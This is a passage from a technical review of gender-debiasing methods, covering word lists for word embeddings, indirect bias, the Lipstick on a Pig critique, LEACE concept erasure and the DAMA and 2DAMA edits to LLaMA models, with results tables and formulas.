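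The individual ratings, which the paper prints in full, show that these percentages count analogies that at least six of the ten workers called stereotyped. Elsewhere the paper defines a majority as five or more. By that definition the number fell from 38 to 13, which is still a large drop. The 13 that remained were:

| She | He | Raters who saw a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| **hostess** | bartender | 8 |
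| **ballerina** | dancer | 7 |
| **colts** | mares | 7 |
| **ma** | na | 7 |
| salesperson | **salesman** | 7 |
| **diva** | superstar | 7 |
| **witches** | vampires | 7 |
| hair salon | **barbershop** | 6 |
| **maid** | housekeeper | 6 |
| soprano | **baritone** | 5 |
| footy | **blokes** | 5 |
| **maids** | servants | 5 |
| dictator | **strongman** | 5 |

The words in bold are on the list of 218, and every row has one because of how the analogies are scored. Once the method has equalised *she* and *he*, they differ only along the gender direction. Two neutralised words have no component along that direction, and neither does their difference, so the analogy they form scores exactly zero. Only a pair with at least one exempted word can score higher. All the analogies printed for the debiased embedding contain one of the 218 words, including the ones the raters found unobjectionable.

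The disappearance of *nurse* and *surgeon* is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The pair could not have appeared on the new list even if the two vectors still carried plenty of information about gender in their other entries. Neutral words can also keep gender associations through one another, as *receptionist* and *softball* do, and this test cannot detect them. The ratings do measure how many stereotypes involve the words that the researchers chose to exempt.

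Counting stereotyped analogies is also not enough to choose the best list. Taking *hostess* and *maid* off the list would remove their analogies, but an empty list would leave even fewer stereotyped analogies, and it would also drop *queen* and *king*, whose definitions include gender. Someone has to weigh the stereotypes removed against the definitions lost.

The exemptions also produced odd analogies. *She* is to *feminism* as *he* is to *feminist* became one of the top analogies, presumably because *feminism* kept its association with women while *feminist*, which is not among the 218 exempt words, lost it. Another was *she* is to *elephant* as *he* is to *lion*, which none of the ten workers thought made sense.

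The list is right that *hostess* means a woman, but most of the raters still saw a stereotype in pairing a hostess with a male bartender. The method can't keep the definition and drop the stereotype, because exempting a word preserves its whole position along the gender direction, including any part that comes from the kinds of work newspapers describe women doing.

### Four classes of words

Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, objected to dividing words into just two classes, gendered and neutral. They argued that *beard* and *bikini* are each associated with one gender, that these associations are not unfair to anyone, and that a recommendation system could use them. They therefore used four classes: feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical.

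People chose the words in every class. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues compiled the feminine and masculine lists, of 223 words each, in 2018. Two annotators chose 1,031 neutral words from the 3,000 most frequent words in English. The stereotypical class is 166 professions from the 2016 study.

Kaneko and Bollegala used these words to train an autoencoder, a network that turns each vector into a new one (the encoder) and then tries to recover the original from it (the decoder). The training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

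$$L=\sum_{k\in\{f,\,m,\,g,\,r\}}\lambda_k L_k$$

The first two penalties, *L<sub>f</sub>* and *L<sub>m</sub>*, are high when a small network fails to predict from the new vectors which words are feminine or masculine. *L<sub>g</sub>* is high when neutral or stereotypical words lie along the gender direction, and *L<sub>r</sub>* is high when the decoder fails to recover the original vectors. The trained encoder can process any word, including words not on the lists.

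These formulas reduce the four classes to three because neutral and stereotypical words incur the same penalties. Moving *nurse* from one class to the other would not change its target. The important boundary is still between words that may keep their gender and words that may not. The main change from 2016 is that words with harmless associations, such as *bikini* with women, can now keep them, whereas the earlier rule about clothing did not allow this.

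Kaneko and Bollegala tested the result on 440 questions, each with four pairs of words. One pair differed in gender by definition (such as *waiter* and *waitress*), one was a stereotype (such as *doctor* and *nurse*), and two had nothing to do with gender. The embedding's answer was the pair whose vector difference was most nearly parallel to the difference between *he* and *she*. That answer was the stereotype in 10.9% of questions for the original embedding, 9.5% after the 2016 method and 8.0% after the new one.

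Differences were larger in 40 questions built on two definitional pairs that the new method had not seen in training. The original embedding chose the definitional pair in 57.5% of these questions, the new method in 65%, and the 2016 method in 25%. The 2016 method chose the stereotype in 47.5%. It may have done worse because it treats gendered words missing from its list as neutral and removes their gender. All 40 questions reuse the same two pairs, so they are weak evidence about gendered words in general.

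### Using dictionary definitions

Dictionaries could remove the need to choose the words by hand, since they already record what words mean. Kumar and colleagues replaced the 2016 classifier with a rule that a word keeps its gender if more than half of the dictionaries consulted use a gendered word to define it. They used two dictionaries, WordNet and Oxford, so both had to meet this condition. An odd definition in just one of them, such as WordNet's definition of *vest*, is therefore not enough for a word to keep its gender under this rule. First names and a short list of basic gendered words also keep their gender, and the method debiases all other words, from *nurse* to *keyboard*.

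Under this rule, dictionary editors make most of the decisions, but the researchers still choose the dictionaries, the basic words and how many dictionaries must agree.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, use no list of gendered or stereotyped words. They average the vectors of the words in a definition, giving rarer words more weight, and treat the result as a description of what the word means. Training then moves the word's new vector towards its definition and away from whatever the old vector contained that the definition does not. *Queen* should keep its female association if its definition refers to a woman, while *doctor* should have a weaker male association if its definition doesn't refer to gender.

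In principle this method works for any kind of bias, because nobody has to specify in advance what to remove. On the test with four pairs of words, the share of stereotyped answers fell only slightly, from 13.4% to 12.3% for one embedding and from 12.0% to 11.4% for another. In the second embedding, the association of men with science and women with art became stronger.

Definitions can also contain stereotypes. Kaneko and Bollegala found that some occupations remained close to *female* after debiasing, and they suspected the definitions were the cause. WordNet defines a *homemaker* as "a wife who manages a household while her husband earns the family income". One of its definitions of *nurse* is "a woman who is the custodian of children", which describes a nanny, not a hospital nurse. The 2021 method normally combines all of a word's definitions, so the nanny definition also affects the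 vector used for hospital nurses.

*Homemaker* also shows how much the 2016 list depended on hand selection. Its WordNet definition contains two of the 14 words in the original search, so it should have come up as a candidate. It is not among the 218 words on the list, although *housewife* is. Presumably Bolukbasi and colleagues decided that a man could be a homemaker, despite that definition.

An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, identified a further problem with the 2021 method. Even a neutral definition consists of words whose vectors may be biased, so its average may be biased as well. They therefore trained an embedding from scratch, starting with random vectors and applying the definitions throughout. One of their penalties compares each word's position along the gender direction with the position of its definition:

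$$J_{\text{proj}}(w)=\left\|\frac{w\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g-\frac{s(w)\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g\right\|_1$$

Here *s*(*w*) is the average vector of the definition. The penalty is zero when the word is exactly as gendered as its definition. The method treats a word with no dictionary entry as neutral, and it needs no separate list to decide which words to debias.

An and colleagues also checked how well dictionary definitions match people's lists. They found no gendered word in the definitions of 39 out of 40 occupations that people stereotype by gender. Of 379 words that earlier researchers had classed as gendered by definition, 327 had a gendered word in their definitions. Checking definitions for gendered words therefore rarely misclassifies a stereotyped occupation as gendered, but it misses about one in seven of the words that researchers classed as gendered.

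Their method still requires a person to choose the pair of words from which the program begins its search for the gender direction, and this choice affected the results considerably. On a test of how strongly an embedding associates male names with careers and female names with family, the effect size was 1.74 in the ordinary embedding. Debiasing reduced it to 1.25 when the search began with *she* and *he*, but only to 1.71 when it began with *mother* and *father*. An and colleagues explain that some words have more varied definitions than others. *Man*, for example, can mean a human being of either sex. Starting from *she* and *he*, the program found sensible words such as *wife* and *brother*, but also *pilipinas* and *yang*.

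Definitions did not always do better than lists. In a test of whether a program links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 11.1 points with the ordinary embedding, 7.9 with the one An and colleagues trained, and 3.9 with an earlier embedding built with hand-compiled lists. An and colleagues suggest that the occupations in the test were probably on those lists, so the earlier method could simply force them to be neutral.

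### Looking up lexical gender

Linguists use the term *lexical gender* for gender that is part of a noun's meaning. *Policewoman* has feminine lexical gender and *nurse* has none, although English speakers may use *she* for either. In *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, Bartl and Leavy (2022) built a program to look up a noun's lexical gender, so that researchers would no longer need to compile and update lists by hand. The program finds and labels gendered words but does no debiasing.

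For each noun, the program takes the first four definitions in Merriam-Webster, WordNet and Dictionary.com and reads the first 20 words of each. It counts masculine words such as *man* and *husband* and feminine words such as *woman* and *wife*. For each dictionary, it labels the noun by whichever kind is more frequent, or as neutral if they tie, and then takes a vote among the three labels. Words ending in *-man*, *-boy*, *-woman* or *-girl* get their label from the ending.

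Bartl and Leavy added the rule about endings because WordNet defines a *businessman* as a person in business, with no mention of men. The search that Bolukbasi and colleagues describe would have missed the word for the same reason, yet it is on their list of 218 words. Either they used a different definition or the word reached the list some other way.

The program's labels matched human labels for 87% of 134 nouns drawn mainly from earlier research and 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia. Members of the research team labelled the Wikipedia nouns and settled disagreements by majority vote.

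Some of the errors come from simply counting gendered words. WordNet defines a *widow* as a woman whose husband is dead, so *woman* and *husband* cancel out. *Pope* came out neutral, probably because lexicographers assume readers know a pope is a man. *Crew* came out masculine because one definition mentions the men who row a racing boat.

The program also labelled *nurse*, *soprano* and *menopause* feminine, which Bartl and Leavy count as mistakes. The label for *nurse* can depend on which definitions a program reads. If "hospital nurse" is the more common meaning, a program that reads only the most frequent sense, as in 2016, would miss the "nanny" sense, while one that reads the first four senses may include it.

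*Menopause* is on the 2016 list of gendered words, but Bartl and Leavy call it neutral because some people who go through it do not identify as women. A better dictionary could not settle this, because the disagreement is about what the word ought to imply. *Bikini* has also been classified both ways. It would be neutral under the 2016 rule about clothing. Kaneko and Bollegala, and later Kumar and colleagues, let it keep its female association, but Bartl and Leavy count it as neutral.

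### Word lists after 2016

The original list remained in use after the experiments it was made for. *Deer*, *lion*, *diva* and *housewife* appear again in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020). The masculine words in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) include *barbershop*, *monastery*, *tailor* and *cialis*, a drug for erectile dysfunction. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) counts *ballerina*, *diva*, *maid* and *seamstress* as female.

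Researchers now use such lists more often to measure bias than to exempt words from debiasing, but questionable entries can cause problems there too. If *seamstress* represents women in a test, the test may record an association with sewing as one with women. Maria Antoniak and David Mimno argued in 2021 that researchers should check why a list's words were chosen before using it, because the words themselves can be biased. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, set out to reproduce the results behind that argument.

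Researchers were still compiling word lists by hand in 2026. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) counts how often models' text uses words from a list of 139 masculine terms, a list of feminine terms and a list of 112 neutral terms. The neutral list lets researchers measure whether a model uses neutral words without treating every word outside the gendered lists as neutral.

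*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, includes *pregnant* among its 21 female terms, with no counterpart among its 21 male terms. It repeats the analysis with two other lists, one of pronouns and words for family members and other roles, and one of first names only. If all three lists give the same result, the result does not depend on whether *pregnant* is female by definition. This check is easier when measuring bias than when removing it, because someone removing bias can compare several lists but must eventually apply one.

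## Associations that survive through other words

A word list specifies how each word should relate to *she* and *he*, but each word's vector also has some similarity to every other word's. After the 2016 method neutralises *nurse* and *receptionist*, neither is closer to *she* than to *he*, but they can still be close to each other and to *hairdresser*. A program can therefore still pick out a group of jobs that mostly women have done. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term *indirect bias* for an association between two gender-neutral words that arises from gender. Sorting words one at a time cannot deal with it, because *softball* and *receptionist* both belong on any list of neutral words and the possible stereotype is in their similarity to each other.

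### How much of a similarity comes from gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for *football* from the vector for *softball* and ranked occupations along the resulting direction. *Pitcher* came first at the softball end, for an obvious reason, but *receptionist* and *waitress* were also in the top five. To tell these cases apart, they split each word's vector *w* into the part along the gender direction *g* and the remainder, *w*<sub>⊥</sub>. They then defined the gender component of the similarity between two words as

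$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

The fraction inside the numerator is the similarity the two words would have after neutralising, so *β* is the share of their original similarity that neutralising removes. Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.22 and each has a component of 0.4 along the gender direction. Gender contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the similarity, which leaves 0.06. Scaling the shortened vectors back to length 1 raises this to about 0.07, so *β* is about 68%.

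These were the five most extreme occupations at each end:

| Softball end | *β* | Football end | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% | footballer | 2% |
| bookkeeper | 20% | businessman | 31% |
| receptionist | 67% | pundit | 10% |
| registered nurse | 29% | maestro | 42% |
| waitress | 35% | cleric | 2% |

Two-thirds of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* came from the gender direction. For *pitcher*, the share was slightly negative because removing gender made *pitcher* and *softball* a little more similar. After debiasing, *infielder* and *major leaguer* moved into the top five words at the softball end, and *receptionist* and *waitress* dropped out.

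However, *bookkeeper* stayed in the top five, and *cleric* rose to second place at the football end. Neither job has an obvious connection with softball or football. The cause may be an accident of the news text or a gender association that the gender direction misses. *β* cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only what lies along that direction. It is zero for any two neutralised words, however much gender information the rest of their vectors contains. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and offer the softball example only as a promising sign.

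### Recovering a word's former gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured what remained in two embeddings after debiasing. The first was the 2016 embedding, whose method researchers often call hard debiasing. The second was gender-neutral GloVe, which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained from scratch in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. GloVe is a widely used algorithm for making embeddings from co-occurrence counts. The gender-neutral version adds penalties during training that push gender information into one coordinate of each vector, which a user can later delete. The penalties also keep the other coordinates of neutral words perpendicular to the gender direction.

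Gender-neutral GloVe had done very well on the tests then in use. On the 440 questions that Kaneko and Bollegala later reused, it selected the definitional pair 97.7% of the time and the stereotyped pair only 1.4%.

Gonen and Goldberg first removed the words that each method's lists marked as gendered. They then took the 500 words that had leaned most towards *he* before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards *she*, and used a standard algorithm to divide their debiased vectors into two clusters without any gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong gender lean and used it to predict which way 4,000 others had leaned. Finally, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and checked how well this count matched the word's original lean.

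| | Before hard debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers former gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original lean | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that both methods mostly hide the bias. They worry less about analogies than about a program that screens job applications. Such a program could learn from past decisions to prefer some implicitly gendered words to others, even if it never saw an applicant's gender.

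This result is unsurprising given the arithmetic of the 2016 method. The similarity of two words is the product of their gender components plus the similarity of everything else. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average gender component of 0.08 across 327 occupations. For two typical occupations, the product is therefore about 0.006, so removing it barely changes their similarity.

The percentages overstate how much stereotype remains. The tests use the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, and the top five on the female side of the hard-debiased list include *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*. *Mums* is female by definition but was missing from the list of such words. On the male side, *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman* all occur in sports reporting. A classifier that recognised only a word's topic, such as sport or childbirth, would still correctly guess which gender many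 of the words were associated with before debiasing.

### Nurse and caregiver

Gonen and Goldberg found that *nurse* remains close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* after debiasing. Nurses and caregivers both look after people who are ill or frail, and anyone explaining either word would mention this. Both jobs have also been done mostly by women, so writers have tended to describe the people who do them in similar ways. The embedding gives the two words a single similarity score, which can therefore reflect both meaning and stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *nursing* is gender-neutral when it means the profession but not when it means nursing a baby. The word has one vector for both senses, which makes it even harder to separate meaning from stereotype.

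People can thus interpret the same remaining similarity as hidden bias or as a sign that the words belong together. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean strongly male but are similar for good reasons. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) argue that *engineer* and *car* may each have a stereotyped link with men, but that their link to each other has little to do with gender and should stay. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about the neighbour test, which may count *chemist* as male only because its neighbours are other sciences whose names once leaned male. Gonen co-wrote both of these papers as well as the 2019 critique, so the two interpretations do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

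Kumar and colleagues use a numerical threshold to decide which associations to remove. They call a neighbour illicit if its *β* with the word exceeds 0.05, and their method moves the word away from such neighbours while keeping it near its original position. They calculate *β* from the original embedding, since it would be zero afterwards. At that threshold, the weighted average share of illicit neighbours was 3.8% in ordinary GloVe, 5.2% in gender-neutral GloVe, 1.5% after hard debiasing and 0.6% after their own method.

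The result depends as much on the threshold as on the method. For ordinary GloVe, the figure is 11.5% at a threshold of 0.03 and 1.5% at 0.07. Kumar and colleagues chose 0.05 because it caught most of the neighbours they considered biased, but no property of the words themselves makes it the right threshold.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed the training text. In about half of the documents, chosen at random, they swapped gendered words such as *man* and *woman*, as well as first names, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names of similar frequency. An embedding trained on this text can still learn that engineers work on cars, but it has much less opportunity to connect the two words through a shared association with men.

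The swap reduced the purity of the gender clusters by 58% on a news corpus and 39% on Wikipedia, which suggests that much of the clustering came from explicit mentions of men and women. A classifier could still recover the former gender association of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia embedding. Some of this remaining association probably reflects subject matter, and some may come from words with no counterpart to swap, such as *uterus*.

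They also tested whether embeddings could complete proper gender analogies, such as *boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*. The best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% on the news corpus and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing therefore damaged some definitional associations but left most of the stereotyped clusters in place.

As with single words, whether to remove such a similarity depends on how a program will use it. If a hiring program marks down applicants who mention softball, women lose out whether *softball* is near *receptionist* because of gender or by accident. For a program that groups medical articles by topic, the closeness of *nurse* and *caregiver* is useful even if it comes partly from the gender of the people who have done the work.

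### When removing a direction is enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection can work when an embedding reproduces the co-occurrence statistics of its text without error. In that case, removing from a word's vector every direction in which the two members of any chosen pair, such as *man* and *woman*, differ is equivalent to training on a text in which the word had the same co-occurrence statistics with both members of each pair.

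The 2016 method does not meet these conditions. It removes only the main direction of difference, and it first scales all vectors to length 1, which discards information the proof depends on. Real embeddings also reproduce their statistics imperfectly.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the word pairs used, so removing the difference between *man* and *woman* doesn't guarantee anything about *policeman* and *policewoman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is one reason Gonen and Goldberg could still find clusters. The guarantee can also hold without any change in how often *nurse* and *receptionist* share a context.

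Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that a sound debiasing method can fail when it is applied to the wrong words. When they used the word list extended by the 2016 classifier, debiasing preserved 16.5% of the appropriate strongly gendered analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones. They then replaced the list with a comparison of two directions, one from pairs like *man* and *woman* and one from stereotyped pairs like *doctor* and *midwife*. They debiased a word only if it lay further along the stereotyped direction, which preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. The comparison still relies on people to identify stereotyped pairs, and it still treats words one at a time.

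Ravfogel and colleagues learned the directions from the data. They trained a classifier to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones, removed the direction it relied on, trained another on what was left, and continued for 35 rounds. After ten rounds, a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, was 54.4% accurate, compared with 80.7% after the removal of ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs. After all 35 rounds, the gender clusters had almost vanished, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

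The choice of direction mattered more than the number of directions removed. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, subtracted the average female-leaning vector from the average male-leaning one and removed only the resulting direction. Linear classifiers could then no longer tell the two groups apart, although a nonlinear one still reached 81.6% accuracy and the neighbour correlation was 0.745. *Shielded Representations* (2023), which uses nonlinear classifiers to find what to remove, reports a lower neighbour correlation of 0.598. Zero correlation would be the wrong target if some of those words are neighbours because of their meanings.

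### The cost to other meanings

Removing more directions might reduce indirect bias further, but each direction also carries other information. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested this trade-off on three kinds of embedding. They found the main directions in which gendered pairs differ and removed them cumulatively, starting with the largest. The largest accounted for about 48% of the variation, and the first ten together accounted for more than 93%.

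Removing the first direction reduced the gender components of neutral words to nearly zero, and removing the rest changed them little. Associations between groups of words, measured with the test that had earlier compared flowers and insects, fell slowly and unevenly as more directions were removed, and sometimes rose again. The vectors also moved further from their original positions and kept fewer of their original neighbours. Kresin and colleagues conclude that no single level of debiasing is best for every embedding and purpose.

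The results on indirect associations fit the earlier experiments, but the evidence of damage is weaker than it looks. Each removed direction is perpendicular to the others, so removing another can never bring a vector closer to its starting point, and the distance was bound to grow. Scores on standard tests of meaning can also be misleading. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that 35 rounds of removal raised agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by removing one targeted direction and then random ones.

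The loss of neighbours is better evidence, though some losses damage a word's meaning and others remove associations that were meant to go. In the GloVe embedding that Kumar and colleagues examined, *housewife* was the fourth-nearest neighbour of *schoolteacher*. Losing *housewife* would lower the stability score exactly as much as losing *classroom*. People would have to judge the lost neighbours pair by pair to separate the two kinds of loss, as crowd workers did for the analogies in 2016.

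## Separating factual gender from stereotype inside a language model

A word embedding has one vector for *nurse*, but a language model computes a new vector for every word at each layer, and these vectors depend on the preceding text. After "The salesperson laughed because", the model predicts the next word from its vector for *because*, which contains whatever the earlier words suggest about the salesperson. If the sentence starts with "The king" instead, that vector contains the information that a king is a man. A list of gendered words therefore can't determine whether to remove gender information from the vector for *because*.

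Removing stereotype therefore requires separating two signals in the same vectors. Limisiewicz and colleagues call the signal from *king* factual gender and the signal from *salesperson* stereotype. They try to remove the stereotype and keep the factual gender.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Their method uses LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. The user supplies vectors from inside a model and a label for each one, such as how stereotypically male the profession in the prompt is. LEACE then finds the matrix *P* that changes the vectors least while hiding the label. If *X* is a vector with the average vector subtracted and *Z* is its label, the problem is

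$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|PX-X\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,Z)=0$$

The first part is the average squared distance that the vectors move. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, so the constraint means that no entry of the new vector tends to rise or fall with the label.

Belrose and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the constraint holds exactly when every category has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score is then also the same for every category, because the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The paper shows that, under this condition, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the vector.

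The problem has an exact solution, which needs no trial-and-error training:

$$P^{*}=I-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma}W,\qquad W=\left(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\right)^{+}$$

Here Σ<sub>*XX*</sub> holds the covariances among the vector's entries, and the superscript + marks a generalised inverse. *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to vary equally in all directions. *P*<sub>*W*Σ</sub> picks out the directions that covary with the label, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from the original vector removes its linear correlation with the label.

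Suppose a vector has two entries, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.5, and only *x*<sub>1</sub> covaries with the stereotype. Setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to zero would satisfy the constraint. LEACE instead replaces *x*<sub>1</sub> with 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>, its best linear prediction from *x*<sub>2</sub>. This hides the stereotype equally well but moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 0.75 instead of 1.

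The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If one group's vectors all lie at 0 along some direction and the other group's are split evenly between −1 and 1, the two averages are equal, but a program that measures distance from 0 can separate the groups perfectly. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could in principle use such a pattern. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

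### The labels define the concept

LEACE erases whatever covaries with the labels, whether it is factual gender or stereotype. The choice of labels therefore determines which associations are removed, as the choice of word lists did for embeddings.

Belrose and colleagues tested gender erasure on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They erased gender from the biographies' vectors in BERT, an older language model. The accuracy of a program that predicted professions from these vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the program predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the program on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

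The label in that test was the person's gender, so LEACE had no basis for treating a pronoun differently from a stereotyped hobby. To erase the link between *nurse* and *she* but keep the one between *queen* and *she*, someone has to supply labels that differ for the two words.

### Measuring the two signals

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, proposed a way to measure both signals at once. They take each prompt's pronoun score *y*, the probability of *he* minus that of *she*, and fit the equation

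$$y=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

The stereotype score *x<sub>s</sub>* and the factual score *x<sub>f</sub>* are crowd ratings of professions from the 2016 embedding study, running from −1 for female to 1 for male. *Lifeguard* has a factual score of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.6. The stereotype coefficient *a<sub>s</sub>* is the change in the model's pronoun preference when the stereotype score rises by 1, and the factual coefficient *a<sub>f</sub>* is the same for the factual score. The constant *b* is the model's general lean towards *he*. Ideal debiasing would bring *a<sub>s</sub>* to zero without changing *a<sub>f</sub>*.

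The equation accounted for about half of the variation in the original LLaMA models' preferences, so its coefficients describe average tendencies and can miss much about individual words.

The same paper introduced DAMA, which edits a model's weights. To find where the gendered prediction came from, Limisiewicz and colleagues added noise to the profession in a prompt and then restored one part of the model's activity at a time. They chose to edit feed-forward layers in the upper-middle part of the network, partly because these seemed to carry less factual gender. For each stereotyped prompt, they searched for the layer's output vectors that would make the model predict *he*, *she* or *they*, and found the directions that best linked the prompts to those vectors. Multiplying the layer's weights by a projection matrix removes these directions without changing the model's size.

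On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, DAMA reduced the stereotype coefficient from 0.235 to −0.005, effectively zero. The method had no mechanism for protecting factual gender, and the factual coefficient also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038, or 12% of its original value.

### A second set of labels

*Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) described a method meant to filter stereotype out of a model's vectors while keeping factual gender. The 2025 method, 2DAMA, has the same aim but edits the model's weights, and it adds a second set of prompts for factual gender. The stereotype set puts 219 professions with no factual gender into 11 templates like "The salesperson laughed because", which makes 2,409 prompts. The factual set puts pairs such as *king* and *queen* into the same templates. The paper reports 13 pairs, which makes 286 prompts, but its appendix lists 23 pairs.

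The pairs determine what the method counts as factual gender. Most are family terms, royal terms or titles, with a few others such as *wizard* and *witch*. None includes a first name or the name of a real person, so the method has no direct example of a fact like Marie Curie's gender.

Limisiewicz and colleagues begin with a theorem about the ideal case. Let *Z<sub>b</sub>* be the stereotype label and *Z<sub>f</sub>* the factual one. The theorem assumes that the two labels are conditionally independent given the vector, meaning that anyone who knows the vector learns nothing more about one label from the other. It also assumes that the vector covaries with the two labels along directions at right angles to each other. Then erasing the stereotype with LEACE leaves the factual signal as it was:

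$$\mathrm{Cov}(P^{*}X,Z_f)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_f)$$

Limisiewicz and colleagues concede that the assumption of conditional independence is "strong and unlikely to hold" in a real model, but their proof doesn't use it. The proof relies on the directions being at right angles, and it treats the whitening matrix as a pure rotation, which it generally isn't. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) give the correct condition in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, that the directions must be at right angles after whitening.

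In the two-entry example, suppose factual gender covaries only with *x*<sub>2</sub>, by 0.4, and so is at right angles to the stereotype in *x*<sub>1</sub>. LEACE replaces *x*<sub>1</sub> with 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>, so the first entry now covaries with factual gender by 0.2, and the theorem's conclusion fails. If factual gender also covaried with *x*<sub>1</sub>, by 0.3, the result would still be 0.2, because LEACE discards everything in *x*<sub>1</sub> that cannot be predicted from *x*<sub>2</sub>.

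### The threshold

For real models, 2DAMA splits the whitened space into perpendicular dimensions and measures how strongly each is linked to the two signals. It then uses a threshold, instead of the theorem, to decide which dimensions to erase.

Limisiewicz and colleagues state their rule for erasing dimensions backwards, both in the preprint and in the version published in October 2025. As written, the rule erases dimensions whose link with factual gender is more than *t* times their link with the stereotype. At the main setting of *t* = 0.05, this would erase the dimensions most strongly linked to factual gender and keep those linked almost entirely to the stereotype. But the edit removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype in every layer, so this cannot be the rule that was used. One figure caption also gives the opposite rule, which keeps a dimension if its stereotype covariance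 is below the threshold. The rule that fits the results is to keep a dimension only when its link with the stereotype is less than *t* times its link with factual gender.

In the first edited layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the method erased 712 dimensions and kept 12. The 12 kept dimensions held about 31% of the covariance with factual gender, so the erasure removed the other 69%. Across all 12 edited layers, the loss ranged from 54% to 69%.

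The signals are less mixed than these losses suggest, because the threshold is so strict that it removes even a dimension linked ten times more strongly to factual gender than to the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose 0.05 because they mainly wanted to reduce bias. A higher threshold would keep more factual gender, but also more of the stereotype.

### How much of each signal survives

The regression better shows how the model's predictions change, because it uses professions outside the 219. The table also includes DAMA-LEACE, a version of DAMA that finds the directions with LEACE but doesn't protect factual gender. The percentages are shares of the original coefficient.

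| Model and method | Stereotype | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| DAMA | 0.144 (62%) | 0.205 (66%) |
| DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 (50%) | 0.171 (55%) |
| 2DAMA | 0.128 (55%) | 0.187 (60%) |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| DAMA | 0.099 (41%) | 0.160 (50%) |
| DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 (40%) | 0.159 (49%) |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 (49%) | 0.206 (64%) |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 0.262 | 0.333 |
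| DAMA | 0.069 (26%) | 0.090 (27%) |
| DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 (32%) | 0.157 (47%) |
| 2DAMA | 0.140 (53%) | 0.209 (63%) |

In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA left 49% of the stereotype and 64% of factual gender. Plain DAMA left 8 percentage points less of the stereotype and 14 points less of factual gender. According to the fitted equation, 2DAMA reduced the lean towards *he* for *lifeguard* from 0.24 to 0.09. For a word that is male by definition and has no stereotype score, the lean fell from 0.42 to 0.23, although ideally it would not have changed.

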